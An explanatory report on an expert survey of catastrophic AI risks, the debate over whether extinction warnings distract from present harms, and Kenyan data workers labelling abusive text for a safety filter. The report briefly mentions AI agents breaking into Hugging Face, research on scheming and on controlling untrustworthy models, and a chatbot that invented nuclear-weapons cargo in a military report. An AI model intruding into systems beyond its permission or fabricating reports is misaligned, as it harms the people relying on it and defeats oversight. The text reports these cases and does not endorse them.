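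### How the survey worked

The survey was a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions several times. After each round, they see the other experts' anonymous answers and reasons and can change their own. Saeri and colleagues ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all three. The survey covered the 24 types of risk in the MIT Repository, so it had no entry for data workers. Saeri and colleagues call the type that covers lost and worse jobs "inequality and unemployment" for short.

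For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, according to how likely each level was over the next five years. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organizations continue their existing practices and take no further measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address the risks. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, of which three matter most here:

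| Level | Deaths | Financial loss | Environmental damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | None | Under $10,000 | None, or minor and reversible |
| Minor | None, but serious injuries | $10,000 to $1 million | Significant but partly reversible |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 | $1 million to $100 million | Severe damage to an ecosystem |
| Severe | Up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion | Widespread ecosystem collapse |
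| Catastrophic | More than 1 million | $100 billion or more | Devastation of a continent, or worse |

MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the survey, told experts to rate each risk by the highest level that any kind of harm could reach, so a risk could count as catastrophic because of financial losses alone. Unlike California's and New York's laws, the survey did not require the harm to come from a single incident, so losses could add up over the five years. One expert accordingly set the catastrophic threshold for AI-enabled scams at $20 billion a year.

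### The ratings

Under business as usual, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe by 2030. With mitigations, only five risks stayed above 10 percent, including environmental harm as well as inequality and unemployment.

The business-as-usual figure for environmental harm, 17 percent, comes from the trade news site PPC Land. The figure may be unreliable, because the same article wrongly names fraud, instead of weapons and cyberattacks, as the experts' most common top concern. For inequality and unemployment, the paper's other results imply a business-as-usual figure between about 11 and 19 percent, because mitigations lowered the estimates and the largest reductions were 8 to 10 points.

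| Risk | Experts who rated it | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with mitigations | Reduction in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 12% | 10 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21% | 12% | 9 |
| Power centralization | 80 | 18% | 11% | 7 |
| Environmental harm | 34 | 17% | 12% | 5 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 125 | About 17% | 9% | 8 |
| Competition between developers | 68 | 16.6% | 7% | 10 |
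| Inequality and unemployment | 66 | About 11 to 19% | 11% | Up to 8 |

These averages are imprecise. Under business as usual, the 95 percent confidence intervals are 15.1 to 27.5 percent for weapons and cyberattacks and 16.9 to 26.4 percent for dangerous capabilities. Environmental harm was rated by 34 experts, the fewest for any risk. If they disagreed about as much as the experts who rated the five most severe risks, the interval around their 17 percent average would be 13 to 20 points wide. The averages therefore can't reliably rank the five risks at 11 and 12 percent, and any of those five could be below 10 percent. Saeri and colleagues use 10 percent only as a reference level for comparing risks.

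Experts rated the severity of a risk only if they said they knew the field, so different groups produced the figures in each row. Only one question asked the whole panel to consider all 24 risks, and it asked which three worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks were chosen most often, by 26.8 percent of experts, followed by power centralization at 23.5 percent. Neither environmental harm nor inequality and unemployment was in the top five, so at most 21.6 percent chose each. The panel didn't necessarily dismiss these two harms, since an average risk would get 12.5 percent if everyone picked three. But the result suggests that specialists' ratings of their own subjects overstate how prominent the two harms are for the whole panel.

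### Why mitigations made less difference

Environmental harm ranks so high in the second scenario mainly because the estimates for other risks fell further. Competition between developers and AI pursuing its own goals started at about the same level as environmental harm, but mitigations lowered their estimates by 10 and 8 points, compared with only 5 for environmental harm.

Saeri and colleagues suggest three explanations for why estimates for some risks fell further than others. Experts may think those risks are easier to reduce, they may think work on them is already under way, or the estimates may have started higher and so had more room to fall. The last explanation can't account for the gap between these three risks, because their estimates started at similar levels. The gap could still be partly due to chance, since only 34 people rated environmental harm.

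The experts' written comments favor the first explanation. One expected large models and their infrastructure to keep consuming energy and straining resources. Another considered environmental risk severe even without AI and thought the political situation made action unlikely. A third described inequality as "deeply entrenched in economic and social systems" and expected automation to eliminate jobs while enriching the owners of AI systems.

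The last two comments explain why governments might fail to act, but the second scenario assumes they do act, at least where it is cheap enough. Cleaner electricity and unemployment benefits already exist, and they would probably reduce these harms at least as much as safety research would reduce the harm from AI that pursues its own goals, which nobody yet knows how to prevent reliably.

Part of the answer may be that experts imagined different measures. The survey described the mitigations in one sentence because its designers worried that a more specific scenario would anchor the responses. An expert who pictured better tests and safeguards for AI models would have expected no effect on a power station, while one who pictured a rapid switch to clean power would have expected a large effect. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that this adds noise to the comparison. They also did not ask which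 measures would work, so the 12 percent is weak evidence that environmental harm is hard to reduce.

They attribute the persistent risks largely to market structure and the distribution of wealth. They conclude that technical safeguards in a model cannot solve such problems, which need competition policy and labor protections. This supports OpenAI's decision to keep unemployment out of its release tests. It also gives governments a reason to include unemployment in their assessments of catastrophic risk, because they control those policies and protections.

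### A catastrophe made of lost salaries

The best objection to the unemployment rating came from a member of the panel. This expert called the question "severely flawed" and gave an example. Suppose 1 million software engineers who earn $100,000 are out of work for a year:

1,000,000 engineers × $100,000 = $100 billion

That is a catastrophe on the survey's scale, although the expert thought it could easily happen in a future that goes well for almost everyone. The scale counts the engineers' losses but not what other people gain from cheaper software. If half of the engineers found equally good jobs after a few months, the total would fall below $100 billion, but the other half would be no better off.

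$100 billion is a very low threshold for a worldwide economic effect, about 0.02 percent of what the world produces in five years. Saeri and colleagues first set the threshold at $10 billion, then raised it after a pilot test because some risks, such as cybercrime, already cost more than $10 billion every year. This left a gap in the scale, since "severe" losses end at $10 billion. The same expert asked which level to choose for a loss between $10 billion and $100 billion.

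The 11 percent figure would look too low if the experts had applied the $100 billion threshold literally. AI could cause that much lost pay by putting 2 million people who earn $50,000 out of work for a year, anywhere in the world, before 2030. Most people who expect AI to replace workers at all would give that a much higher chance than 11 percent. Many of the experts probably had something far worse in mind. The scale's wording encouraged this, because its description of a catastrophic financial loss starts with "economic collapse", even though its range begins at $100 billion, a loss that can occur without a collapse.

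An average can hide such a difference in interpretation. If one expert in ten took the number literally and answered 90 percent, while the rest thought of economic collapse and answered 2 percent, the average would be 10.8 percent, which is not close to anyone's estimate. The real panel may not have been divided so neatly, but Saeri and colleagues report that experts disagreed most about the probability of the worst outcomes. They also warn that experts may have focused on whichever kind of harm was easiest to quantify, such as financial loss.

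### What the environmental rating measures

Environmental harm could count as catastrophic because of the deaths it causes, the money it costs or the damage it does to nature. Yuelin Han and colleagues' projection of about 1,300 deaths in 2030 from powering US data centers gives a rough idea of the first two. If all five years of the survey period were that bad, 6,500 people would die, well within the "severe" level. Public health costs of $20 billion a year would total $100 billion, just enough for "catastrophic", but most of that is not direct financial loss. The early years would also probably cost less than the last, which would put the total in the gap between "severe" and "catastrophic".

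The third route is the devastation of a continent, and it is very hard to imagine AI causing that by 2030. None of the experts' comments on environmental harm that Saeri and colleagues published describes such devastation or a million deaths. The experts mention strained electricity grids, water use, conflicts over data center sites, and insurers whose models no longer predict natural disasters well. One expected the harm to stay minor or moderate at companies with efficient infrastructure and good environmental management.

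The insurance comment is about climate change, to which AI contributes only a small part. An expert who thought climate change might do catastrophic damage by 2030 could have rated environmental harm highly without believing that AI would make much difference. Slattery (2026), one of the survey's designers, announced the results in a forum post, *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*. Vasco Grilo asked in a comment how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk instead of just AI. Grilo suggested that if the answer was "not much", AI might merely have become associated with risks that already existed.

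The survey would have measured environmental risk better if it had asked experts to compare the chance of catastrophe with and without AI, which is how Ord measures a risk factor. The 12 percent may include a good deal of climate risk that would exist without AI. This is less of a problem for most of the other 23 risks. The risk of AI pursuing its own goals, for example, did not exist before AI.

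### Beliefs, and whose beliefs

The survey collected beliefs, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes to check them against. In *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Burnham quotes Slattery as saying, "We're not saying these things are definitely going to happen". Saeri and colleagues nevertheless argue that many frameworks for managing risk would treat a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, and they cite US guidelines on dams. Engineers can compare their estimates with a long history of dams that held or failed, so a 10 percent estimate for a dam is much better supported than one for an AI risk.

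Even with mitigations, the average rating stayed above 5 percent for all 24 risks. These include exposure to toxic content, which would have to cause something like a civil war to reach the top level on its scale. People dividing 100 points among five levels may put a few on each to be safe. If so, the first few points of every estimate carry little information.

The panel probably worried more about AI than most people who know the subject, because its members chose to take part in a survey on AI risks and many of them study the risks they rated. This applies to weapons as much as to the environment, so it is a reason to lower all the estimates, not to reject the ones for environmental harm and unemployment. The panel's geography could have had the opposite effect, since only five of the 211 experts whose region is known came from Africa or Latin America, where mining, electronic waste and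 badly paid data work do much of their harm.

### From $100 billion to 800 million deaths

Forecasting tournaments, in which participants predict future events and often debate their predictions, have produced far lower estimates. Saeri and colleagues report tournament estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 percent for an AI catastrophe by 2030, but these counted only disasters that kill at least 800 million people, about a tenth of humanity. The survey's 12 percent for environmental harm alone is more than 30 times the highest tournament estimate for AI as a whole.

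The difference has several causes. A catastrophe in the tournaments required 800 times as many deaths, and financial losses alone did not count, however large. Many tournament participants were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, who tend to give extreme outcomes much lower probabilities than subject experts do. Saeri and colleagues chose subject experts because they doubted that generalists knew enough to tell 24 technical risks apart.

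The threshold probably accounts for a large part of the difference. Saeri and colleagues found their results consistent with those of forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten, citing a question on the website Metaculus about whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. That is a loose match, since it would allow a true figure of 1.2 percent where the experts said 12. Still, the estimates are much closer when both use a threshold in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

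The same harms can be tested against both thresholds. The last row adds a hypothetical pandemic for comparison.

| Harm by 2030 | Size | Level in the survey | Share of the tournaments' 800 million deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million engineers lose a year's pay | $100 billion, no direct deaths | Catastrophic | 0% |
| Pollution from powering US data centers | Up to 6,500 deaths | Severe, if only deaths count | 0.0008% |
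| A pathogen designed with AI | 10 million deaths | Catastrophic | 1.25% |

All three fall below the tournaments' threshold, even the pandemic, which would be among the worst disasters in history. A threshold this high therefore also excludes much of what people fear from weapons. But a pathogen might kill 80 times as many people, whereas a larger wave of layoffs would mostly add to the financial loss. At the survey's ratio of $100,000 per death, 800 million deaths would correspond to $80 trillion, more than half of what the world produces in a year.

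Almost anyone would call unemployment on that scale a catastrophe, but few people expect it by 2030. A scheme that covers only extinction or comparable disasters can leave out the job losses rated "catastrophic" in the survey, unless they lead to something worse. OpenAI cannot exclude them on that basis, because a few million lost jobs could reach its threshold of hundreds of billions of dollars.

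## Do warnings of extinction draw attention away from present harms?

Some critics object less to the threshold in any one scheme than to the amount of talk about extinction, which they argue takes attention from harms AI already causes. If they are right, those harms get less attention even where a scheme has a good reason to omit them. The dispute became prominent in March 2023 and revived in September 2026. Experiments on public opinion mostly contradict the critics. The evidence on research and legislation is more mixed, and some of it suggests that environmental harm and data work are neglected for other reasons.

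### Two public statements and a reply

The dispute began with the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated March 22 that called on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed it that month (Goudarzi, 2023), and the total later passed 31,000. The letter asked whether people should "automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones", and whether they should risk losing control of civilization. It also called for well-funded institutions to deal with the economic disruption. It did not mention energy, emissions or data workers, although it cited the "Stochastic Parrots" paper and the 2021 taxonomy by Weidinger and colleagues, which both discuss environmental harm.

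The four authors of "Stochastic Parrots", Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, replied on March 31. They agreed with some of the proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but found them "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype", as Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes them. The harms they wanted people to discuss were the exploitation of workers, the theft of data, fake media that helps those already in power, and control passing into fewer hands, according to The Servitor's *AI Ethics and Actions Beyond the Hype*. Environmental harm is not on this list, even though their own paper had covered it. The summary in DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* calls for regulation that prevents exploitative labor practices. (DAIR is the Distributed AI Research Institute,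 which Gebru founded.)

Mitchell also says in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that the letter's priorities benefit the institute's supporters, and that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have". The Musk Foundation gave the institute about €3.5 million in 2021, more than any other listed donor, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*.

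Two months later, on May 30, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement calling on the world to treat the risk of human extinction from AI as "a global priority", like pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) added that it was crucial to address the harm AI was already doing. But the immediate risks that the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, named there were malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment, none of which is an environmental harm or clearly a labor one.

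In Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning*, Dylan Baker, an engineer at DAIR, called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" and thought it distracted the public and regulators.

### Four claims in one

The word "distraction" covers at least four claims, which need different evidence:

- Public concern: people who hear about extinction worry less about present harms.
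- Research: scientists and funders move from present harms to hypothetical ones.
- Legislation: governments write rules for future disasters in place of rules for current problems.
- Company interests: the warnings help the businesses that build AI.

Critics often make several arguments at once. The June 2023 *Nature* editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argues that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages investment and weakens the case for regulation, and that a narrow group of executives and technologists dominates the conversation. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, adds that large companies can present themselves as the only credible experts on safety, and that the public may accept present harms to avoid an apocalypse.

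In a 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres group seven movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, under the acronym TESCREAL. They argue that the ideas behind the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) go back to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They say that the discriminatory attitudes of that time are still common among the people who build AI, and that these people harm marginalized groups and centralize power while using the language of "safety" to avoid being held to account. Gebru and Torres want researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead, because engineers can write safety protocols for those.

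In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Brennan questions whether the TESCREAL label is informative, since it covers a loosely connected group of beliefs. The label is also hard to apply to the professors of climate change and pandemics who signed the extinction statement. Even if the history behind the label is right, it doesn't show that the danger of extinction is imaginary, or that concern about it led anyone to stop working on a present harm.

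The paper is more useful as an explanation of priorities. Someone who gives enormous weight to future generations, as Bostrom's maxipok rule does, will consider a small change in the chance of extinction more important than almost any harm to one group of people. Some prominent people say this openly. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) quotes Max Tegmark, a cofounder of the Future of Life Institute, who said in 2023 that once humanity is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter".

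### What people think after reading about extinction

The claim about public concern is the easiest to test. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested it in three online experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The first experiment had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

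Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants into four groups. One group read five news headlines about AI as a threat to human existence, each with a short introductory text. Another read five about AI's immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and the control group read none. The headlines came from real articles, which the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite in the style of the New York Times so that they differed in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years (in the second and third experiments), and how large the impact would be.

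The extinction headlines did make people more worried about extinction. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. If the critics were right, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen at the same time. The results for those ratings were:

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | Significant after correction |
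|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | No |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | Narrowly not |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | No |

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four would look significant at the usual 5 percent level even if the headlines had no effect.

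Only one of the seven results favors the critics. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would have a smaller impact, but the result narrowly missed significance (an adjusted P of 0.051, against a threshold of 0.05). The third, larger experiment did not repeat this result, and its figures imply that a true fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is unlikely. Participants in the second experiment rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, while those in the third rated all of them, so the third does not completely rule out the earlier result. The other six results all point the opposite way. Participants also consistently rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

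This is good evidence against the simplest version of the claim, but the experiments have limits. Five headlines are little exposure compared with years of news coverage, which the control group had also lived through. Participants could rate every risk a ten, whereas a foundation that spends a million dollars on one problem cannot spend it on another. Hoes and Gilardi measured opinion, so their results don't directly show whether the warnings affect budgets, laws or research agendas. The immediate risks they name include bias, misinformation and job losses, but not energy use or the treatment of data workers.

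Some readers have concluded more from the study than it supports. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes it to show that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a literature review, likewise treats the result as evidence about individuals, which leaves open whether warnings of extinction divert funding, expertise and regulatory attention from present harms.

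Another reason to doubt that extinction warnings crowd out the public's other worries is that they may not have moved people very much. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found that messages about existential risk had not produced sustained mobilization, and that concern about AI rises when people hear about issues closer to them, such as job loss or mental health. The study predates the alarm of September 2026, so its findings may be less true now.

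### What researchers publish

Silva and Oduro provide the best figures on research. They had language models classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers accepted between 2020 and 2025 by ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. They identified 2,182 papers on AI safety and 4,226 on AI ethics.

Safety grew from 0.5 percent of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025, when it overtook ethics. The number of ethics papers also rose, from 318 to 1,213 a year, slightly faster than the conferences grew. At the machine learning and language conferences alone, ethics' share fell to 4.2 percent. The overall figures show no decline in ethics research, though it might have grown faster if safety had been less popular.

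Silva and Oduro reach a bleaker conclusion because they focus mainly on anti-Black racism. Only 11 percent of the safety papers mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 percent of the ethics papers, and none mentions Black communities. They worry that this narrow view of harm will become the default for evaluating AI as the field grows.

They also found little research on catastrophe. Just 28 of the 2,182 safety papers, or 1.3 percent, were mainly about scheming and deception by AI, tests for dangerous capabilities, methods for controlling untrustworthy models, or biological risks. Seventy-two percent were about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), attacking models to find their weaknesses, or training them to behave as intended.

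The 1.3 percent figure is too low as a measure of work meant to prevent catastrophe. Silva and Oduro gave each paper a single main topic and counted interpretability separately, though many people study it because they hope to catch a model that is deceiving its users. Adding papers on alignment training and supervision of advanced models would raise the share to about 25 percent, and adding interpretability would raise it to about 60 percent. The count also covers only the conferences' main tracks, while some work on dangerous capabilities appears in workshops, preprints and company reports.

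Even so, the figure complicates the critics' argument, because most of the new safety papers aim to make models easier to understand, harder to attack and better behaved, which also helps sell products today. If anything has crowded out ethics at the technical conferences, it is mostly this work rather than research on human extinction.

The counts for environmental and labor harms are more revealing still:

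| Main topic | Papers, 2020 to 2025 |
|---|---|
| Fairness and discrimination | 1,778 |
| Privacy and surveillance | 976 |
| Labor and data work | 58 |
| Environmental and societal impact | 33 |
| Scheming, dangerous capabilities, control and biological risks | 28 |

Labor and the environment together account for about 2 percent of the ethics papers. The researchers who wrote them were mostly not thinking about extinction, but they still neglected both subjects in favor of bias and privacy. Some relevant work will have appeared elsewhere, since labor economists rarely submit to these conferences and a paper on energy-efficient training might count as ordinary machine learning. But if everyone in the safety field switched to ethics and chose topics as ethics researchers do now, only about one in fifty of their papers would be on these subjects.

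### What legislators and officials take up

The philosophers Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) give the fullest reply to the critics in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. They break the distraction argument into premises and find most of them unsupported. Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so the group is not neutral, but readers can judge their arguments without knowing that.

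People who doubt that warnings of extinction draw attention away from present harms cite government action. In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job displacement. They also cite a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, which found that interest in AI ethics, measured by web searches, had grown or held steady while extinction was in the news, and that organizations working on ethics were still getting funding.

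Half of the California example is now out of date, because Newsom signed SB 53, which defines catastrophic risk narrowly, in September 2025. However, SB 53 did not replace the laws on deepfakes. State politicians in general seem unlikely to become preoccupied with extinction, since none of the state committees that Migineishvili and colleagues examined mentioned AI pursuing its own goals.

The International AI Safety Report comes closer to what the critics describe. When its editors narrowed its scope in 2026, they dropped the environment, so a focus on dangerous capabilities did displace coverage of a present harm. The UN panel has done little to make up for the omission. The report came out of the Bletchley Park summit, and Swoboda and colleagues defend that summit's focus on existential risk as normal for an international meeting, just as climate summits put global warming ahead of habitat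 loss and air pollution.

Warnings of extinction are harder to blame for the later cut to environmental coverage. The 2025 edition came out 20 months after the extinction statement and still covered the environment at length. The cut followed from the decision to concentrate on new capabilities, which an editor could have made without being influenced by the statement.

Swoboda and colleagues concede that there can be some trade-offs, since present and future harms may call for different measures. They are right that attention is not always zero-sum, because a scandal about one danger can make legislators interested in others. But an agency's budget, or a report with a fixed number of authors and a deadline, is closer to zero-sum than public opinion is. None of these studies tracks how governments and foundations divided their money between present and future harms over several years, which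 would be the most useful thing to know.

### Who gains from the warnings

Companies might benefit from talk of extinction even if no one planned it. Tech Policy Press' *Artificial Intelligence and the Ever-Receding Horizon of the Future* notes that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, signed the extinction statement shortly after suggesting that European regulation might force the company to leave Europe. The proposed rules dealt with present concerns such as copyright and privacy. An executive can sincerely fear a future system and still prefer discussing it to discussing rules that cost money now.

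Swoboda and colleagues answer that industries normally play down the dangers of their products, as tobacco companies did, and that telling governments a product could kill everyone is a risky way to avoid regulation. They think ChatGPT's success explains the surge in investment better than the warnings do. They also note that many academics and others with no stake in the companies signed the statement.

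The laws passed since then support them on the amount of regulation. California and New York used the idea of catastrophic risk to put new duties on the largest developers, so it strengthened the case for rules. But these laws do not require a company to buy cleaner electricity or pay its annotators more. Companies may therefore benefit from the choice of harms the rules cover, even while they face more rules overall. This claim is much smaller than the Nature editorial's, and it doesn't depend on anyone's motives.

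### The argument returns in September 2026

By the autumn of 2026, warnings of extinction had become harder to dismiss as science fiction. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Then several chief executives, including Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk, called for slower development.

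In *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, published in The Intercept, Lennard (2026) finds the timing of the executives' warnings suspicious, since they came just as people across the political spectrum were turning against data centers and AI in classrooms. Lennard doesn't claim to know whether the executives believe their own warnings, and argues that it makes no difference, because the warnings give them "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms". This is the most defensible version of the charge, since it doesn't depend on what executives secretly think.

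In Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026), Branko Marcetic calls the whole debate beside the point. He thinks rogue agents deserve investigation, but that AI is already dangerous because it makes mistakes and people trust it too much. The main example, reported by CNN, is an American military analyst who used a chatbot to write a report on a Chinese ship's cargo. The chatbot falsely listed parts for a nuclear weapons program among the cargo. American planes had already taken off to support boarding the ship when officials realized the report was nonsense.

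The example is powerful, but it is a strange one to set against worries about extinction, because Marcetic stresses that a war between the United States and China could go nuclear and threaten human survival. The case therefore shows that a present failure can lead to catastrophe, which is close to how Hendrycks and colleagues connect the two. It is less useful for making the case about harms that don't lead to catastrophe, such as a data worker's low pay.

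Phillips (2026), in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, also in Jacobin, replied from the left to this kind of argument. The article takes up the charge of "criti-hype", a term for criticism that exaggerates a technology's power and so helps the companies that sell it. Phillips grants that Silicon Valley has oversold things before, including crypto and the metaverse, but points out that the boy who cried wolf did eventually meet one, so a history of false alarms is no substitute for looking at the evidence. Many of those who are worried have no stake in the industry, such as Andrew Bailey, who runs the Bank of England and has warned about risks to banks.

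Phillips is more convincing on whether the danger is real, especially against critics who describe AI as elaborate autocomplete. But a real danger can still draw attention from other problems, so this doesn't answer Lennard. The UK's AI Security Institute, which Phillips cites as an independent voice, has moved from evaluating ethical concerns to evaluating cyberattacks and catastrophic risks. That may well have been the right decision, but it is what critics mean when they say that attention to catastrophe displaces other work.

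Lennard's article has a similar problem. It describes the opposition to data centers in September 2026 as a mass movement. That opposition should have been weak if three years of warnings about extinction had distracted the public from present harms.

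## The data workers behind safety training

The best-documented harm to data workers came from an effort to make a chatbot safer. In November 2021 OpenAI began sending tens of thousands of text passages to Sama, a San Francisco company whose staff in Kenya, Uganda and India label data for technology firms. Many passages described child abuse, murder, torture or suicide in graphic detail. Workers in Nairobi labeled them so that OpenAI could build a filter for ChatGPT. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, reconstructed the project from payslips, internal documents and interviews with four of the workers.

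### The task and the pay

OpenAI signed three contracts worth about $200,000 in total, for text about sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Perrigo puts the number of workers at about three dozen, while Rowe (2023), in *‘It’s destroyed me completely’*, puts it at 51. Accounts of the workload differ much more:

| Who gave the figure | Passages per day | Time for each in a nine-hour shift |
|---|---|---|
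| Sama | 70 | Nearly 8 minutes |
| Three workers, to Perrigo | 150 to 250 | 2 to 4 minutes |
| Mophat Okinyi, a former worker, to Rowe | Up to 700 | Under 1 minute |

The passages ran from about 100 words to well over 1,000. Most people need about four minutes to read 1,000 words, so a worker with 250 passages to label would have had to skim the long ones.

Junior labelers earned a base salary of 21,000 Kenyan shillings (then about $170) a month, plus about $70 because the material was explicit. They took home $1.32 to $1.44 an hour after tax, and the senior staff who checked their work could earn up to $2. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for the work. Sama replied that workers could earn $1.46 to $3.74 an hour after tax, without saying which jobs paid the most, and that the $12.50 also covered buildings, benefits and supervisors.

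All four workers told Perrigo that the job had scarred them mentally. One had recurring visions of a scene of sexual abuse. Okinyi told Rowe that he began to avoid people and project paranoid stories onto them, and that his pregnant wife left him because he had changed. These accounts come from a few people, some of whom were campaigning against the companies, so they do not show what share of the team became ill.

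Sama said licensed therapists were available at any time, but the workers said sessions were rare because of pressure to be productive. OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health. It also said it had understood that workers could refuse any task without penalty and that Sama would limit their exposure. OpenAI had chosen the material but did not employ the people who read it, which made it easy to leave their welfare to Sama.

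The project ended eight months early. In February 2022, Sama also collected 1,400 images for OpenAI, some of them in a category for child sexual abuse. OpenAI called this a miscommunication and said it had not opened those files. Sama canceled all its work for OpenAI. Most of the labelers moved to jobs without the $70 bonus, and others became unemployed. One labeler told Perrigo that the team had answered management, "for us, it was a way to provide for our families".

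### Courts, worker groups and wages since then

In July 2023 four of the former labelers petitioned Kenya's parliament to investigate both companies and to regulate the outsourcing of harmful technology work. OpenAI acknowledged that the work had been "challenging" (ITWeb Africa, *OpenAI responds to Kenya's 'toxic work' petition*). More than two years later Kenya still had no law on data annotation (AFP, 2025). Parliament has instead considered a bill that could limit the liability of outsourcing companies. Thirty-five technology workers challenged the bill in court, saying that the president had promised in December 2024 to change the law to protect Sama from lawsuits (petition summarized by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre).

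The main lawsuits concern a related group, the moderators whom Sama employed to review Facebook posts. Daniel Motaung, who says the job left him with post-traumatic stress disorder, sued Sama and Facebook's owner, Meta, in May 2022. Meta argued that it had never employed him and that Kenyan courts had no jurisdiction over it. The courts rejected the jurisdiction argument in 2023 and again on appeal in 2024, but the labor court postponed a ruling in February 2026, which delayed a trial, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta & Sama lawsuit*. In a second case, about 185 moderators are seeking $1.6 billion (Associated Press' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court*). The Guardian reported in December 2024 that a Nairobi psychiatrist had diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in 144 of them. People who sue over an injury are more likely than their colleagues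 to have one, but 144 diagnoses are hard to dismiss as isolated cases.

Data workers have also organized. The Data Labelers Association in Nairobi had 800 members by October 2025. It wants better pay, mental health care and an end to strict confidentiality agreements, according to 404 Media's *'AI Is African Intelligence'*. Its vice-president, Ephantus Kanyugi, told AFP that labelers have to zoom in on the wounds of dead people to trace their outlines for an AI system. He and others who worked for Remotasks, a platform owned by the American company Scale AI, say it sometimes closed their accounts just before payday. Scale AI told CBS News that it had paid for all work that followed its guidelines.

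The most systematic evidence on conditions comes from Fairwork (2025), a research project at the University of Oxford that scores employers out of ten. Sama first scored zero in 2023, then five after it promised 24 changes. Its score fell to three in 2025, when the researchers couldn't confirm that it had made seven of those changes. The researchers interviewed 32 workers but had no access to Sama's offices, and they stress that a missing point means they lacked evidence that Sama met a standard, not necessarily that it violated one. Workers reported that they weren't paid for time spent in meetings, in wellness sessions or correcting their own labels. Sama then changed its rules to pay for this time.

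In August 2025 Sama raised its lowest salary in Kenya to 30,805 shillings ($238) a month, 47 percent more than the basic pay on the OpenAI project before adjusting for inflation. In dollars, that is almost exactly what a junior labeler on that project had earned with the bonus for explicit material. Fairwork still considers it less than a living wage, because Sama's calculation leaves out food for a worker's dependents. Sama also gave nobody a permanent contract, however long they had worked there.

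In April 2026 Meta ended a large contract and Sama announced 1,108 layoffs, mostly of people who trained AI, according to HapaKenya (2026). Fairwork had counted just over 3,000 Sama workers in Kenya, so about a third lost their jobs. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that in November the Oversight Lab, a Kenyan rights group, called for compensation for data workers and tighter rules for outsourcing.

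### From a label to a filter or a reward

A safety filter of the kind OpenAI wanted is a small AI model called a classifier. Making one takes five steps:

1. The developer defines categories, such as sexual violence, and collects text that might belong in them.
2. Workers read each passage and choose its category.
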